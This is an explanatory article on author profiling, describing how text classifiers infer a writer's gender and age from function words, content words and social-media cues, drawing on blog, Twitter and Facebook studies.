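# How content words reveal a writer's gender and age

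## How classifiers infer gender and age from text

Author profiling infers a writer's attributes, such as gender, age or native language, from text alone. It is part of computational stylometry, the statistical study of how people write, and grew out of an older problem in that field called authorship attribution. In attribution, an investigator has writing samples from several known candidates and tries to determine which of them wrote a disputed text. Profiling has no candidates to compare, so it relies on the observation from sociolinguistics that groups of people who write in the same language and genre differ in how often they use particular words and constructions.

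Profiling uses word counts that reflect what a writer chose to discuss, which of several near-equivalent words they picked, and facts about their life, although people often describe it as reading the writer's style. How much each contributes matters to anyone who wants to hide their gender or age, because changing style, changing vocabulary and leaving things unsaid are different tasks.

Several groups have reasons to infer a writer's gender or age. Argamon, Koppel and colleagues (2009), in *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text*, mention police who have too few or too many suspects, and companies that want to know what sort of person likes their products. Peersman, Edwards and colleagues (2022), in a survey for cybercrime research, add child protection, where the profiler may have only one post to work from. Chatbot companies now try to identify minors too. OpenAI says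 in *Age prediction in ChatGPT* that it estimates whether a user is under 18 partly from the general topics the user talks about, along with signals such as the time of day and the age of the account. Anthropic, which restricts its Claude chatbot to adults, flags users who state that they are minors, and has described work on a classifier for subtler conversational signs.

A correct guess can expose something the writer had kept private. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) call large-scale inference from indirect cues in ordinary posts a major privacy threat. A wrong guess can send an investigation after the wrong people, or put an adult into the teenage version of ChatGPT until they supply a live selfie or a government ID. Models can also report high confidence when they are wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six language models to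 match three handwritten exam answers to their writers. One model attributed the 17-year-old's formally worded answer to an adult in 90% of trials, while reporting 88% average confidence across its answers. The test used only three texts, so it shows that this error can happen but doesn't measure how common it is.

### From text to score

The raw material is a collection of texts whose writers' gender or age the researchers already know, or think they know. Software turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers with one entry per feature. A feature can be anything countable: a word, a punctuation mark, a grammatical pattern. The entry is usually a relative frequency, the count divided by the length of the text, so that long and short texts are comparable. A learning algorithm then assigns a weight to every feature, and the program scores an unseen text with the formula

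s = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i in the text, wᵢ is its weight, and b is a constant equal to the score of a text in which every feature is zero. With two classes, the sign of the score determines which one the classifier predicts.

In this example, a gender classifier in which positive means "female" scores the sentence "haha my husband loves the new software". The weights below are invented, the features are simple counts, and b is −0.1.

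| Word | Count | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| haha | 1 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| my | 1 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| husband | 1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| loves | 1 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| the | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| new | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| software | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The contributions add up to 1.8, so s = 1.7 and the output is "female". Logistic regression, a common learning method, also converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s), which is about 0.85. If "brother", with an invented weight of zero, replaces "husband", the score falls to −0.3, the probability of "female" falls to about 0.43, and the output becomes "male", although the grammar of the sentence is the same. Real classifiers add up hundreds or thousands of contributions, most of them small, and a single word seldom determines the output for a long text.

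With more than two classes, such as age bands, the algorithm learns a separate set of weights for each class and assigns the text to the class with the highest score. The same word can therefore raise the score for one class and lower it for another. In the blogs that Argamon and colleagues (2009) studied, "haha" was among the strongest cues for teenagers, and "husband" was among the strongest for writers aged 33 and over.

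The learning algorithm fits weights that reproduce the known labels, but it can overfit, producing weights that describe the training texts perfectly and fail on new ones. *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media* (Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen, 2012) gives the example of a word such as "John" that three men and no women happen to use in the training data. A classifier could treat "John" as near-certain proof of a male writer, whatever the rest of the text contained. The usual remedy is regularization, which penalises large weights so that no single word counts for too much on little evidence.

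Researchers check for overfitting by testing on texts the algorithm has not used. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the collection at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the remaining one, and repeat until every part has been the test set. Studies report the average accuracy over the ten rounds. Bamman and colleagues trained on eight parts, used another to set the strength of the regularization, and tested on the last.

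That number should be compared with a baseline, the accuracy reached by always guessing the most common class. Men made up 56% of the Twitter users in Bamman and colleagues' data, so a program that always answered "male" would be right 56% of the time. In the blog collection of Argamon and colleagues (2009), 42.7% of the writers fell into the largest of three age bands. An accuracy of 60% would be about 17 points above the baseline for age in the blogs, but only 4 points above the baseline for gender on Twitter. Cross-validation also tests a program only on texts from the collection it was trained on, which share the same subjects, period and habits. A good result therefore shows that the cues work in that collection, but not whether they work elsewhere.

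Newer systems often replace word counts with the output of a language model. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) applies classifiers, including logistic regression of the kind just described, to Reddit comments, but takes their input from an embedding model, a network that turns a passage into a list of numbers. These classifiers still pick up gender and age, but they don't have a weight for each word, so it is harder to find out which words influenced a prediction.

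### What the labels record

A classifier's accuracy measures how often it agrees with the dataset's labels, which are rough. Nearly all the datasets record gender only as male or female, take it from users' own reports or first names, and group ages into a few broad bands.

Bamman and colleagues matched each user's first name against US Social Security records and assigned the majority gender for that name. For the median user, 99.6% of people with the same first name had the assigned gender. The method assumes that users give their real names, which the researchers thought was mostly true in aggregate but unsafe to assume for any individual. They also object to dividing users into two genders, since a study that starts with two categories can only find differences between those two. Some sampling methods build stereotypes into the data. Bamman and colleagues point to an earlier Twitter study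 that identified men and women by their links to fraternities, sororities and hygiene products.

Argamon and colleagues (2009) used the ages bloggers reported and sorted them into three groups, 13–17, 23–27 and 33–47. They excluded bloggers whose ages fell between these groups, so the system has no correct category for a 20-year-old. They did this because many blogs ran for several years, and a writer could have moved from one age group to the next in that time. They acknowledged that the gaps might make the task slightly easier than it would be in real life.

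Labels can also come from the texts themselves. RedDust, a dataset described in *SPARC* (2026), covers more than 300,000 Reddit users. Its labels for attributes such as age and gender are based on a search for phrases in which users disclose them. People who disclose their age online may write differently from those who don't.

### Subject, manner and disclosure

Profiling research groups the parts of speech into content words and function words. Content words are the nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs that carry meaning about the world, such as "software" or "husband". Function words, such as "the", "of" or "she", play a grammatical role and have little meaning of their own. Languages gain new content words all the time but hardly ever gain new prepositions.

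A feature can also be an n-gram, which is a run of n neighbouring items such as words or characters. "My husband" is a word 2-gram and "hus" is a character 3-gram, so a system that counts only short strings of letters can still pick up pieces of content words. Researchers also replace each word with its part of speech and count runs of those, which records sentence structure but discards most of the vocabulary.

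A collection of blogs contains far more distinct words than a study can comfortably use, and researchers need some way to choose among them. One common measure is information gain, the amount by which knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the class:

gain = H(class) − H(class | feature)

H is entropy, measured in bits; it equals 1 when two classes are equally likely and 0 when the class is certain. Suppose that 50 women and 50 men write blogs, and that 18 of the women and 2 of the men use a certain word. Before we check whether a blogger uses the word, the uncertainty about the blogger's gender is 1 bit. It is 0.47 bits among the 20 who use the word and 0.97 among the other 80. The weighted average is 0.87, so the gain is 0.13 bits. A word that equal numbers of women and men use has a gain of zero, however common it is. Argamon and colleagues (2009) kept the 1,000 sufficiently frequent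 words with the highest gain and called them content-based features.

A classifier's calculation does not take into account why a word separates the groups, and the labels researchers give to features can hide the reason. The term "lexical" causes the most confusion because it covers any kind of word or word-like item. Bamman and colleagues' list of the 10,000 most frequent items on Twitter includes emoticons and punctuation marks as well as nouns and verbs. When researchers credit a classifier's accuracy to lexical features, subject matter may therefore account for much or little of it.

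The word "linux" is topical, meaning that its frequency depends mainly on the subject under discussion, and a writer who turns from computers to gardening will stop using it. "Haha" is an expressive word, which fits almost any subject and reflects the writer's manner. "Husband" can be evidence of the writer's own circumstances. A writer who mentions "my husband" is more likely to be a woman, though this isn't conclusive, since men have husbands too. The phrase "her husband" is about someone else. A classifier that counts only single words treats "husband" the same way in both phrases, while one that uses word 2-grams can give the phrases different weights.

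Many words indicate both topic and style. Bamman and colleagues give the example of "basketball", "bball" and "hoops", which name the same subject but differ in style, as part of their argument that topic and style cannot be fully separated. But a writer trying to hide their gender or age still makes two separate decisions here: whether to mention the sport, and which word to use for it. The second is a paraphrase choice, meaning a choice between expressions with nearly the same meaning, such as "yummy" and "tasty". Changing "hoops" to "basketball" removes the slang but still shows that the writer is discussing the sport.

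### Why early studies counted function words

Early profilers tried to avoid the problem by leaving out content words, an idea they took from authorship attribution. In a famous case recounted by Peersman and colleagues, researchers showed that they could determine who wrote the disputed Federalist Papers, essays supporting the US Constitution, by comparing the distribution of function words in those texts with that in other writings by the three candidates, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay. Function words such as "of" and "the" are common in any text of reasonable length, whatever its subject, so a difference in their rates is less likely to come from the subject alone.

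Content words are riskier to rely on because they may be artefacts of a particular writing situation, as Argamon and colleagues (2009) warned. In their own work on native language, the words that best identified Spanish students writing in English included "restoration", "comedy" and "hardcastle". The students wrote on assigned topics, and the instructions probably varied from country to country, so the classifier was probably detecting the essay topic rather than the writer's native language.

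Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni (2002), in *Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender*, applied the function-word approach to gender and reported an accuracy of about 80%. This was surprising because some earlier writers had expected no difference between men and women in formal prose. The researchers used 566 documents from the British National Corpus, mostly books and articles, with equal numbers by men and women in each sub-genre. Without that balance, a classifier could have scored well by separating novels from science rather than men from women. They counted 405 function words, as well as punctuation marks and single parts of speech, pairs and triples, such as the preposition, article and noun in "above the table".

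Koppel and colleagues' learning algorithm started every feature at a net weight of zero and went through the training texts one at a time. After each mistake, it adjusted the weights, with the largest changes for the features most prominent in the misclassified text. It kept cycling through the texts until it made no more errors or had gone 100 rounds without improving. Function words alone identified the writer's gender with 73.7% accuracy, parts of speech alone with 70.5%, and the two together with 77.3%, against a baseline of 50%. Training and testing only on fiction raised accuracy to 79.5%, and only on non-fiction to 82.6%. With just eight features for each gender, accuracy was still 76.8% on fiction and 79.1% on non-fiction.

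These are strong results for features with so little meaning, but they come from documents averaging about 34,000 words, far more text than most people leave online under one name. A classifier trained on fiction did barely better than chance on non-fiction, and vice versa. Some of the frequencies that Koppel and colleagues report, per 10,000 words, may explain why.

| Word | Fiction, men | Fiction, women | Non-fiction, men | Non-fiction, women |
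|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 520 | 418 | 611 | 614 |
| with | 59 | 67 | 57 | 68 |
| he | 145 | 135 | 48 | 48 |
| she | 67 | 139 | 9 | 22 |

In fiction, a high rate of "the" suggests a male author. In non-fiction, men and women use it at the same rate, which is higher than the rate for male novelists. A classifier trained on novels would therefore tend to label non-fiction as written by men, regardless of the author's gender.

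*Gender, Genre, and Writing Style in Formal Written Texts* (Argamon, Koppel and colleagues, 2003) compared men's and women's writing in 604 documents, about 25 million words. Men and women referred to people and things equally often overall, but women used more pronouns, especially "I", "you" and "she", and men used more determiners and quantifiers, such as "a", "that", "one" and "some". Two articles from the same linguistics journal illustrate the contrast, though they don't show how regular it is. The woman's passage begins "My aim in this article", and the man's begins "The main aim of this article". The researchers described the women's writing as more "involved" and the men's as more "informational", terms they borrowed from the linguist Douglas Biber and offered only as suggestive names for features that occur together. They thought it was too early to propose a cognitive cause. Almost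 all the features typical of men were also typical of non-fiction, and the researchers asked whether men and women might read, and learn to imitate, different kinds of text.

Even function words partly reflect content. The largest proportional gap in the table is for "she", which female novelists used about twice as often as male novelists. Novelists use "she" mostly because there is a woman in the scene. Argamon and colleagues (2003) checked 1,000 proper nouns by hand and found that male authors likewise used "he" and "him" more because they wrote more about male characters.

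## Blog studies comparing style features with content words

Blogs are closer to everyday writing than the books and articles in the early studies. In August 2004, Jonathan Schler, Moshe Koppel, Shlomo Argamon and James Pennebaker downloaded tens of thousands of blogs from blogger.com, and over the next five years they published three analyses of how the writing varied with age and gender. All three compared style features with content words, and content words predicted age better each time. Style features predicted gender better in 2006, but content words did in 2009. The result probably changed partly because the researchers had moved some words from one group to the other.

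### The Blog Authorship Corpus

The public version of the data, *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, contains 681,288 posts by 19,320 bloggers, totalling more than 140 million words. The average blogger contributed about 35 posts and 7,250 words, roughly a fifth the length of the documents in the 2002 study of books and articles. Each file lists the blogger's self-reported gender and age, and sometimes their industry and astrological sign.

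Argamon, Koppel and colleagues (2007) built the corpus for *Mining the Blogosphere* from every blog on one blogging site with at least 500 words, at least 200 occurrences of common English words, and a stated gender and age. They set aside a random tenth for choosing features, which left 46,947 blogs. Over 60% of the bloggers aged 17 or younger were female, and over 60% of the older ones were male. A program could therefore have reached 60% accuracy on gender just by telling younger bloggers from older ones. To prevent this, the researchers deleted blogs at random until each age group had equal numbers of males and females.

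The final groups contain 8,240 bloggers aged 13–17, 8,086 aged 23–27 and 2,994 aged 33–47. The oldest group is so small that a program could reach 84.5% accuracy without ever choosing it, so overall accuracy for age mostly reflects how well a program separates teenagers from people in their twenties. The researchers treated everything a blogger had posted as a single text, so their results apply to whole blogs rather than single posts, which give a profiler much less text to work with.

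Researchers still use the corpus to test whether profilers transfer to other kinds of text, and they also use it for newer purposes. For example, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) uses 50 bloggers from the corpus to test how well a language model can imitate an individual writer.

### Accuracy with each feature set

The first analysis, *Effects of age and gender on blogging* (Schler, Koppel and colleagues, 2006), used close to 300 million words, a larger sample than the public corpus. The style features were function words, parts of speech, hyperlinks and words missing from the dictionary, including blog words such as "lol". The content features were the content words with the highest information gain. Style features predicted gender better than content features did, but content features were slightly better for age. Using all the features,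 the classifier identified gender with 80.1% accuracy and age group with 76.2%.

*A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) stresses that style features predicted gender better than content words did, "despite the strong stereotypical differences in content" between male and female bloggers. This result surprised people who expected the subjects of the blogs to matter most.

In the second analysis, Argamon and colleagues (2007) used the 19,320 blogs of the public corpus. They represented each blog by the frequencies of 377 function words and of the 1,000 words with the highest information gain for age. They trained two learning algorithms on these features, Bayesian multinomial regression, which is a form of logistic regression designed to resist overfitting, and Winnow, which corrects its weights after each mistake. For gender, they used a different list of 1,000 words, chosen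 for that task. They reported gender results only for the function words and content words combined, with 79.3% for the regression and 80.5% for Winnow.

The third analysis, by Argamon and colleagues (2009), used the same number of blogs and the regression method, but a new set of style features. The researchers arranged articles, auxiliary verbs, conjunctions, prepositions and pronouns into trees. One branch runs from pronouns to words for the speaker and ends in "I", "me" and "my". The program measured how often each word and each branch occurred, so it could use the overall rate of first-person pronouns even when no single pronoun was distinctive.

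| Analysis and target | Style features or function words | Content or most informative words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, age, regression | 69.4% | 76.2% | 77.4% |
| 2007, age, Winnow | 67.7% | 75.9% | 75.0% |
| 2009, age | 66.9% | 75.5% | 77.7% |
| 2009, gender | 72.0% | 75.1% | 76.1% |

The baseline is 42.7% for age and 50% for gender. (The text of the 2009 paper credits "both style and content features" with over 76.1% on age. That is true only of the two combined, as its own table makes clear.)

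Word lists predicted age more accurately than grammar did, by 6.8 to 8.6 points, whichever algorithm or style features the researchers used. Most of the remaining errors involve people in their twenties. In the 2007 analysis, the classifier distinguished teenagers from the oldest group with over 96% accuracy, but was less accurate at separating either group from the one in between.

### Why the ranking for gender changed

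The 2006 study counted "lol" as style, but the 2009 study counted it as content, along with "haha" and "wanna". All three are expressive words, so treating the 2009 content score as a measure of topic overstates how much topic matters. The 2006 study also counted hyperlinks as style, although they have little to do with grammar. They partly indicate what sort of blog someone keeps, since men and older people wrote most of the "filter" blogs, which collect links to other sites.

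Moving such items from style to content should make content look stronger, and it did for both gender and age. Content had trailed style on gender but now led by 3.1 points, and its slight lead on age grew to 8.6 points. "Haha" and "lol" were among the five strongest content cues for teenagers in 2009, so the change would plausibly affect age. It could also affect gender, because women in the 2007 analysis made more use of a group of words that included "lol", "awesome" and "cool".

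The reclassification can't be the whole explanation, however, because the algorithms and samples also changed. With identical features, the choice of algorithm changed the 2007 results by up to 2.4 points, not much less than the 3.1-point gap for gender in 2009. Whether style features helped also depended on the algorithm. Adding function words to the informative words raised accuracy on age by 1.2 points with the regression but lowered it by 0.9 with Winnow.

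Accuracy also depended on the choice of style features. In 2009 the researchers found that their classifiers lost 5–10% of accuracy when restricted to function words, without the broader grammatical categories. That would put function words well below the 66.9% that the full style set achieved on age. Yet the 377 function words in the 2007 analysis had reached 69.4% on the same task. The two lists evidently differed, and the older, simpler one worked better. The claim that style predicts age with 67% accuracy therefore applies to one list of features, and a different list could raise or lower the figure.

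The 2007 list of the "most informative" words may have included function words, since the formula for information gain doesn't exclude them. If so, grammar contributed to the list's 76.2% accuracy. The researchers nonetheless took the result to mean that age is most closely related to topic. The strongest content cues they listed in 2009 included no ordinary function words, while "the" and "of" were among the strongest style cues, which suggests that they had separated content words from function words by then.

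Even so, the studies classified some borderline items differently. The 2007 study counted "im", the contraction without its apostrophe, as a content word, while in the 2009 study it was the strongest style cue for teenagers. It combines a pronoun and a verb, so it belongs with grammar, but the missing apostrophe is what identifies the teenager.

One solution is to treat slang as a separate type of feature, as *Stylometric Analysis of Bloggers’ Age and Gender* did in 2009. It also tested average sentence length. According to *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology*, non-dictionary words combined with content words predicted age group with 80.3% accuracy and gender with 89.2%, while sentence length had no significant correlation with either. The gender accuracy is far higher than in the three earlier analyses, but it comes from slang and content words combined, so it doesn't show how well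 slang alone predicts gender.

### How far the two signals overlap

Raw accuracy makes the feature sets look more alike than they are, because it includes the baseline. Subtracting the baseline leaves the gain that each feature set provides. Dividing that by the gain from both sets gives the share that each recovers by itself. For content words and gender in 2009, the calculation is

(75.1 − 50.0) / (76.1 − 50.0) = 25.1 / 26.1 ≈ 96%

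| 2009 results | Gain from style | Gain from content | Gain from both | Share recovered by style | Share recovered by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 22.0 points | 25.1 points | 26.1 points | 84% | 96% |
| Age | 24.2 points | 32.8 points | 35.0 points | 69% | 94% |

Adding style features to content words raises accuracy by only 1.0 point for gender, or about 190 more of the 19,320 bloggers, and 2.2 points for age, while adding content words to style features raises it by 4.1 points for gender and 10.8 for age. The 2007 regression results for age give similar shares, 97% for the word list and 77% for function words.

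The two shares add up to well over 100% because style and content carry much of the same information. Some excess would appear even if they didn't, since accuracy has a ceiling and each new cue has fewer errors left to correct. A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Suppose that the style score and the content score each follow a normal distribution within each gender, with equal spread, and that within each gender the two scores are unrelated. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an accuracy of 72.0% corresponds to Φ(0.58) and one of 75.1% to Φ(0.68). The best combination of the two would then have an accuracy of

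Φ(√(0.58² + 0.68²)) = Φ(0.89) ≈ 81%

The actual combination of style features and content words reached 76.1%, only one percentage point better than content words alone. The content words already contained most of the information that the style features could have added.

Argamon and colleagues (2007) reached a similar conclusion with a different method, multiple regression, which estimates the effect of some variables while holding others constant. The effects of content essentially disappeared when they controlled for style, and vice versa.

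The strongest cues for each gender in the 2009 study suggest how a writer's topic affects style. For women, the style cues were personal pronouns, especially "I", "me", "him" and "my", and the content cues were "cute", "love", "boyfriend", "mom" and "feel". It is hard to write much about a boyfriend without "him" and "my". For men, the style cues included determiners and the words "the" and "of", and the content cues were "system", "software", "game", "based" and "site". Those content words mostly refer to things rather than people, and a writer discussing them needs articles more than pronouns.

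The kind of text also affects grammar, whoever writes it. *Manual LIWC* (2018), the handbook of a program that counts words by category, gives average rates for six kinds of text, including an expanded version of the 2006 blog collection. Articles ("a", "an" and "the") make up 6.0% of the words in blogs, 4.3% in natural speech and 9.1% in the *New York Times*. First-person singular pronouns make up 6.3% of the words in blogs and 0.6% in the newspaper. A blogger who comments on the news may write a little more like a newspaper, with more articles and fewer uses of "I". *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey of methods for recognising authors across different kinds of text, notes that some function-word patterns attributed to gender reflect genre conventions.

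Argamon and colleagues considered whether the choice of content might determine style, or whether a single preference, such as for a certain genre, might determine both. They thought something more general was highly probable, because the grammatical differences between male and female bloggers were virtually the same as those they had found in published fiction and non-fiction. This similarity is a fair reason to doubt that blogging habits alone explain the pattern, but it doesn't rule out subject matter as the cause, since male and female authors may also write books about different subjects.

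Because the two kinds of evidence overlap, a writer who removes only one to hide their gender leaves most of the signal in place. A profiler trained only on grammar keeps 84% of the gain without using words such as "boyfriend" or "software". Vocabulary matters more for predicting age, but grammar alone still provides more than two-thirds of the gain.

### A rare word and a common one

In the 2006 frequency tables, men and women differ proportionally much more in their use of the content word "husband" than in their use of determiners, a style feature that includes "the" and "a". Women used "husband" 1.38 times per 10,000 words and men 0.28 times, so women used it almost five times as often. Men used determiners 619 times per 10,000 words and women 525 times, so men used them 18% more often.

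| In a blog of 7,250 words | Expected for a man | Expected for a woman |
|---|---|---|
| "husband" | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Determiners | 449 | 381 |

If men and women wrote equal amounts, women would write 83% of the occurrences of "husband", while men would write only 54% of the determiners. One "husband" is therefore much stronger evidence of gender than one "the". But many blogs never use the word "husband". If its uses were scattered at random, it would appear at least once in 63% of women's blogs and 18% of men's. The true shares are probably lower, because bloggers who write about their husbands tend to do so repeatedly, and those without husbands have little reason to use the word.

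*Manual LIWC* reports that words for family members average 0.44% of a text, with a standard deviation of 0.63 percentage points. Because a rate can't fall below zero, a standard deviation larger than the average means that many texts have few of these words and some have a great many. A classifier that relies on such words needs hundreds of different ones, so that most writers use at least a few.

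A blog of average length contains hundreds of determiners, and the expected gap between a man's count and a woman's is 68. If each man wrote at exactly the male rate and each woman at exactly the female rate, random variation would shift the count by only about 20 either way, and determiners alone would identify the writer's gender about 95% of the time. The full set of style features was right 72% of the time, which suggests that determiner use varies a lot among writers of the same gender.

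The determiner count is an unreliable cue to gender because writers of the same gender differ so much from one another. The closest figure in *Manual LIWC* is for articles, whose standard deviation averages 1.79 percentage points across the six kinds of text. In a 7,250-word blog, that is about 130 words, nearly twice the gap between the genders. With that much variation and a normal distribution, the determiner count would identify a writer's gender correctly only about 60% of the time. The manual's average covers tweets and short essays as well as blogs, so it may overstate how much bloggers vary, but the true accuracy must still be far below 95%. A longer text wouldn't solve this, because it would only make the measurement of one writer's rate more precise, and many women have a higher rate than many men.

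Content words are also easier for a writer to control than style features. A woman can decide not to mention her husband, but she would find it much harder to notice that she uses 68 fewer determiners than the average man, and adding them would mean rewriting sentences throughout her blog.

### Words that are both "older" and "male"

In these blogs, many of the same words indicate both a writer's gender and age. Argamon and colleagues (2007) began with the 1,000 most frequent words in the corpus, of which 677 were content words. They used factor analysis to find 20 groups of words that tend to occur in the same blogs. Most groups correspond to a topic, such as Politics, School or Religion, but a few, such as Swearing, are closer to a way of writing.

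In these blogs, older people and men used more words about politics, religion, business and the internet, while younger people and women swore more and used more words about conversation, daily life at home, fun and romance. Older bloggers and men also used more articles and prepositions, and younger bloggers and women used more personal pronouns, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs.

Only three word groups did not fit the pattern. Family words were more common among older bloggers and women, and music words among younger bloggers and men. Use of school words declined with age but showed no significant gender difference.

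Individual words gave an even more regular result. The researchers took the 316 words that were among the 1,000 most informative for both age and gender, and calculated two ratios for each word w:

log(rate among men / rate among women) and log(rate at 33–47 / rate at 13–17)

A positive first value marks a "male" word, and a positive second value marks an "older" word. The correlation between the two was 0.71. For 315 of the 316 words, the values had the same sign, meaning that older bloggers also used the words that men used more. The exception was "husband", which is typical of women and older writers.

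Because the age groups were balanced, this isn't simply a result of most teenage bloggers being girls. But the method of choosing the words may have exaggerated it. The researchers selected the 316 words using the tenth of the blogs they had set aside before balancing the groups. If that tenth had the same surplus of teenage girls and adult men as the rest, words typical of both would have looked more informative than they were, and words typical of older women would have tended to drop out.

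Argamon and colleagues proposed that both patterns come from a single difference in psychological focus, with younger and female bloggers writing more about their inner and personal lives and older and male bloggers writing more about the outside world. This describes the word groups well enough, but the study didn't measure focus separately from the words, so it can't show that focus causes the differences.

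Whatever the cause of the link, a woman of 40 who blogs about politics and business uses many words that push a gender classifier towards "male", and a boy of 15 who writes about his friends and feelings uses many that push it towards "female". A teenager who imitates an adult's vocabulary to seem older will probably seem more male as well.

### Cues that belong to 2004

Argamon and colleagues warned in 2009 that accuracy figures based on content words might be too optimistic, because the words can reflect the writing situation rather than the writer. Content words alone identified students' native language with 82.3% accuracy, but the students were writing on assigned topics. This objection is weaker for blogs, because bloggers choose their own subjects. The words for technology and relationships do reflect what these men and women wrote about. Still, the researchers cautioned that the cues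 suited this collection of blogs, and that other kinds of text might need different ones.

Some of the words reflect when the blogs were written. The Politics group, typical of older and male bloggers, includes "bush", "kerry" and "iraq" because the researchers collected the blogs three months before the US presidential election between George W. Bush and John Kerry. Associating "kerry" with older men would have done little to help a classifier predict age or gender a few years later.

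Expressive words can also go out of date. The researchers compared people of different ages rather than following the same people over time, so, as they acknowledged, they couldn't separate the effects of age and generation. If teenagers wrote "lol" because they were young, the word should still indicate a teenager today, but if they wrote it because they had grown up with online chat, they may have kept the habit. The teenagers in the corpus are between 35 and 40 in 2026, so they are now in the age group that the classifier identified by "wife", "husband" and "children".

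## Twitter and Facebook studies using the full vocabulary

The blog researchers mostly counted features they had picked beforehand, such as function words or a list of 1,000 informative words. Researchers studying Twitter and Facebook counted nearly everything a user typed, including misspellings, emoticons and punctuation, and used a learning algorithm to identify the informative items. Accuracy for gender rose to about 90%, but with thousands or millions of features it became harder to tell what the classifiers' predictions were based on.

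*Classifying Latent User Attributes in Twitter* (2010), an early study by Delip Rao and colleagues, still relied heavily on hand-picked markers of style, such as emoticons, ellipses, repeated letters ("nooo waaay") and interjections ("ah", "hmm"). In a test on about 1,000 users, these markers alone predicted gender with 72% accuracy. Words and word pairs alone reached 69%, and adding them to the markers made almost no difference.

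With so few users, a short list of common markers has an advantage, because most individual words are too rare to show a reliable difference. In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) measured the effect of sample size by counting how many of 24,530 words and phrases from Facebook messages differed significantly between women and men in random samples of different numbers of users.

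| Users in the sample | Words and phrases with a significant gender difference |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0 |
| 500 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 1,489 |
| 50,000 | 13,152 |

In the largest sample, the use of more than half of the common words differed by gender, though usually by very little. An algorithm needs data from a great many people to learn such small differences, and social media provided that data.

### Tweets, names and profiles

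Twitter didn't ask users for their gender, but many linked to a blog whose profile page did. In 2011 Burger, Henderson and colleagues, in *Discriminating Gender on Twitter*, used these links to label about 184,000 users by gender. To check the labels, they read the Twitter descriptions of 1,000 users. Of these, 150 gave an obvious clue to the user's gender, such as "mother to 3 boys", and the clue matched the blog profile in all 136 cases where the profile stated a gender. The researchers noted that people who misrepresent their gender may do so in both places.

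Their program recorded whether each user had ever typed a given string of up to five characters, or a given word or pair of words. It ignored how often. The tweets alone produced 13.4 million such features, and the users' names and descriptions another 2.2 million. The learning algorithm was Winnow, which also appeared in the blog studies. These are the results on the development set, the users the researchers tested on while building the system:

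| Text available to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "female") | 54.9% |
| One tweet | 67.8% |
| Profile description | 71.2% |
| All tweets | 75.5% |
| Screen name, such as "jsmith92" | 77.1% |
| All tweets, screen name and description | 84.3% |
| Full name | 89.1% |
| All four fields | 92.0% |

On a final test set the researchers had kept aside, accuracy was 66.5% with one tweet, 74.5% with all tweets and 91.8% with all four fields.

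The 92.0% accuracy is weak evidence of how women and men write, because the full name alone gave 89.1%. Adding the tweets, screen name and description raised accuracy by only 2.9 points. A user could hide their gender better by changing "John Smith" to something neutral than by rewriting every tweet, but the classifier could still guess correctly from the tweets about three times in four.

Burger and colleagues also gave the same task to workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Five workers judged each of the 18,380 users in the development set after seeing all of that user's tweets. Individual answers were right 60.4% of the time, and majority votes 65.7%. A statistical method that gave more weight to reliable workers raised this to 67.3%, well short of the classifier's 75.5%. Of the 130 workers who judged at least 100 users, only about 5% did better than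 the classifier.

This comparison probably understates what people can do. About a third of the users in the training data wrote in a language other than English, and the workers judged every user in the development set, so some workers must have guessed from tweets they couldn't read. Some were also careless. The average of each worker's score is 68.7%, higher than the 60.4% for individual answers, because a few workers who scored poorly gave a large share of the answers. The workers also had only their own ideas of how women and men tweet to go on, whereas the classifier had learned from 146,925 labelled users.

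### The strongest cues in tweets

Burger and colleagues ranked the tweet features by mutual information with gender, which the blog studies call information gain. Women made up 55% of all users, so a feature points to a woman if more than 55% of the people who use it are women.

| Rank | Feature | Share of its users who are women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ! | 60% |
| 4 | love | 68% |
| 8 | :) | 70% |
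| 10 | my | 64% |
| 12 | haha | 71% |
| 30 | <3 (a heart) | 86% |
| 31 | cute | 83% |
| 624 | Googl | 32% |
| 626 | hair | 75% |

Hardly any of the 38 strongest features name a subject. Eight are "love" or part of it, seven contain an exclamation mark, seven are emoticons and six are bits of laughter. Most of the others are "my", "i" and "so". The researchers counted "love" as content, as the blog researchers had in 2009. But people can love anything from a song to a football club, so the word is better evidence of a writer's manner than of their subject.

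The ranking may understate the importance of subject matter because it favours features that many people use. An exclamation mark ranks first because it is so common, although it raises the chance that a user is a woman only from 55% to 60%. A heart, which is rarer, raises the chance to 86% but ranks thirtieth. Topical words are rarer still, so each ranks low, but there are thousands of them and together they may contribute a lot. Some entries in the list also overlap, since "lov", "love" and "ove" all reflect the same habit.

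Only five of the top 1,000 features were more typical of men, so the classifier identified many men by what was missing from their tweets, such as hearts, laughter and exclamation marks. A woman who stopped using these would remove some of the best evidence of her gender, and the classifier would be more likely to classify her as a man.

### Averages that hide different groups

Bamman and colleagues reached 88.0% accuracy from tweets alone, without names or descriptions. They studied 14,464 users in the United States and gave their classifier the 10,000 most common words and word-like items. Their result is 12.5 percentage points above the all-tweets figure of Burger and colleagues. Much of the difference probably comes from the amount of text, since Bamman and colleagues had about 640 tweets per user and the earlier study had an average of 22.

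More than 500 items were significantly more typical of each gender. The women's list included emotion words, emoticons, "lol", "omg", drawn-out spellings and most of the family words, such as "mom", "sister" and "husband". The men's included swear words, numbers, technology words, "wife" and "bro". Neither list included any articles or determiners, although determiners had been one of the classic signs of male authorship in books and blogs.

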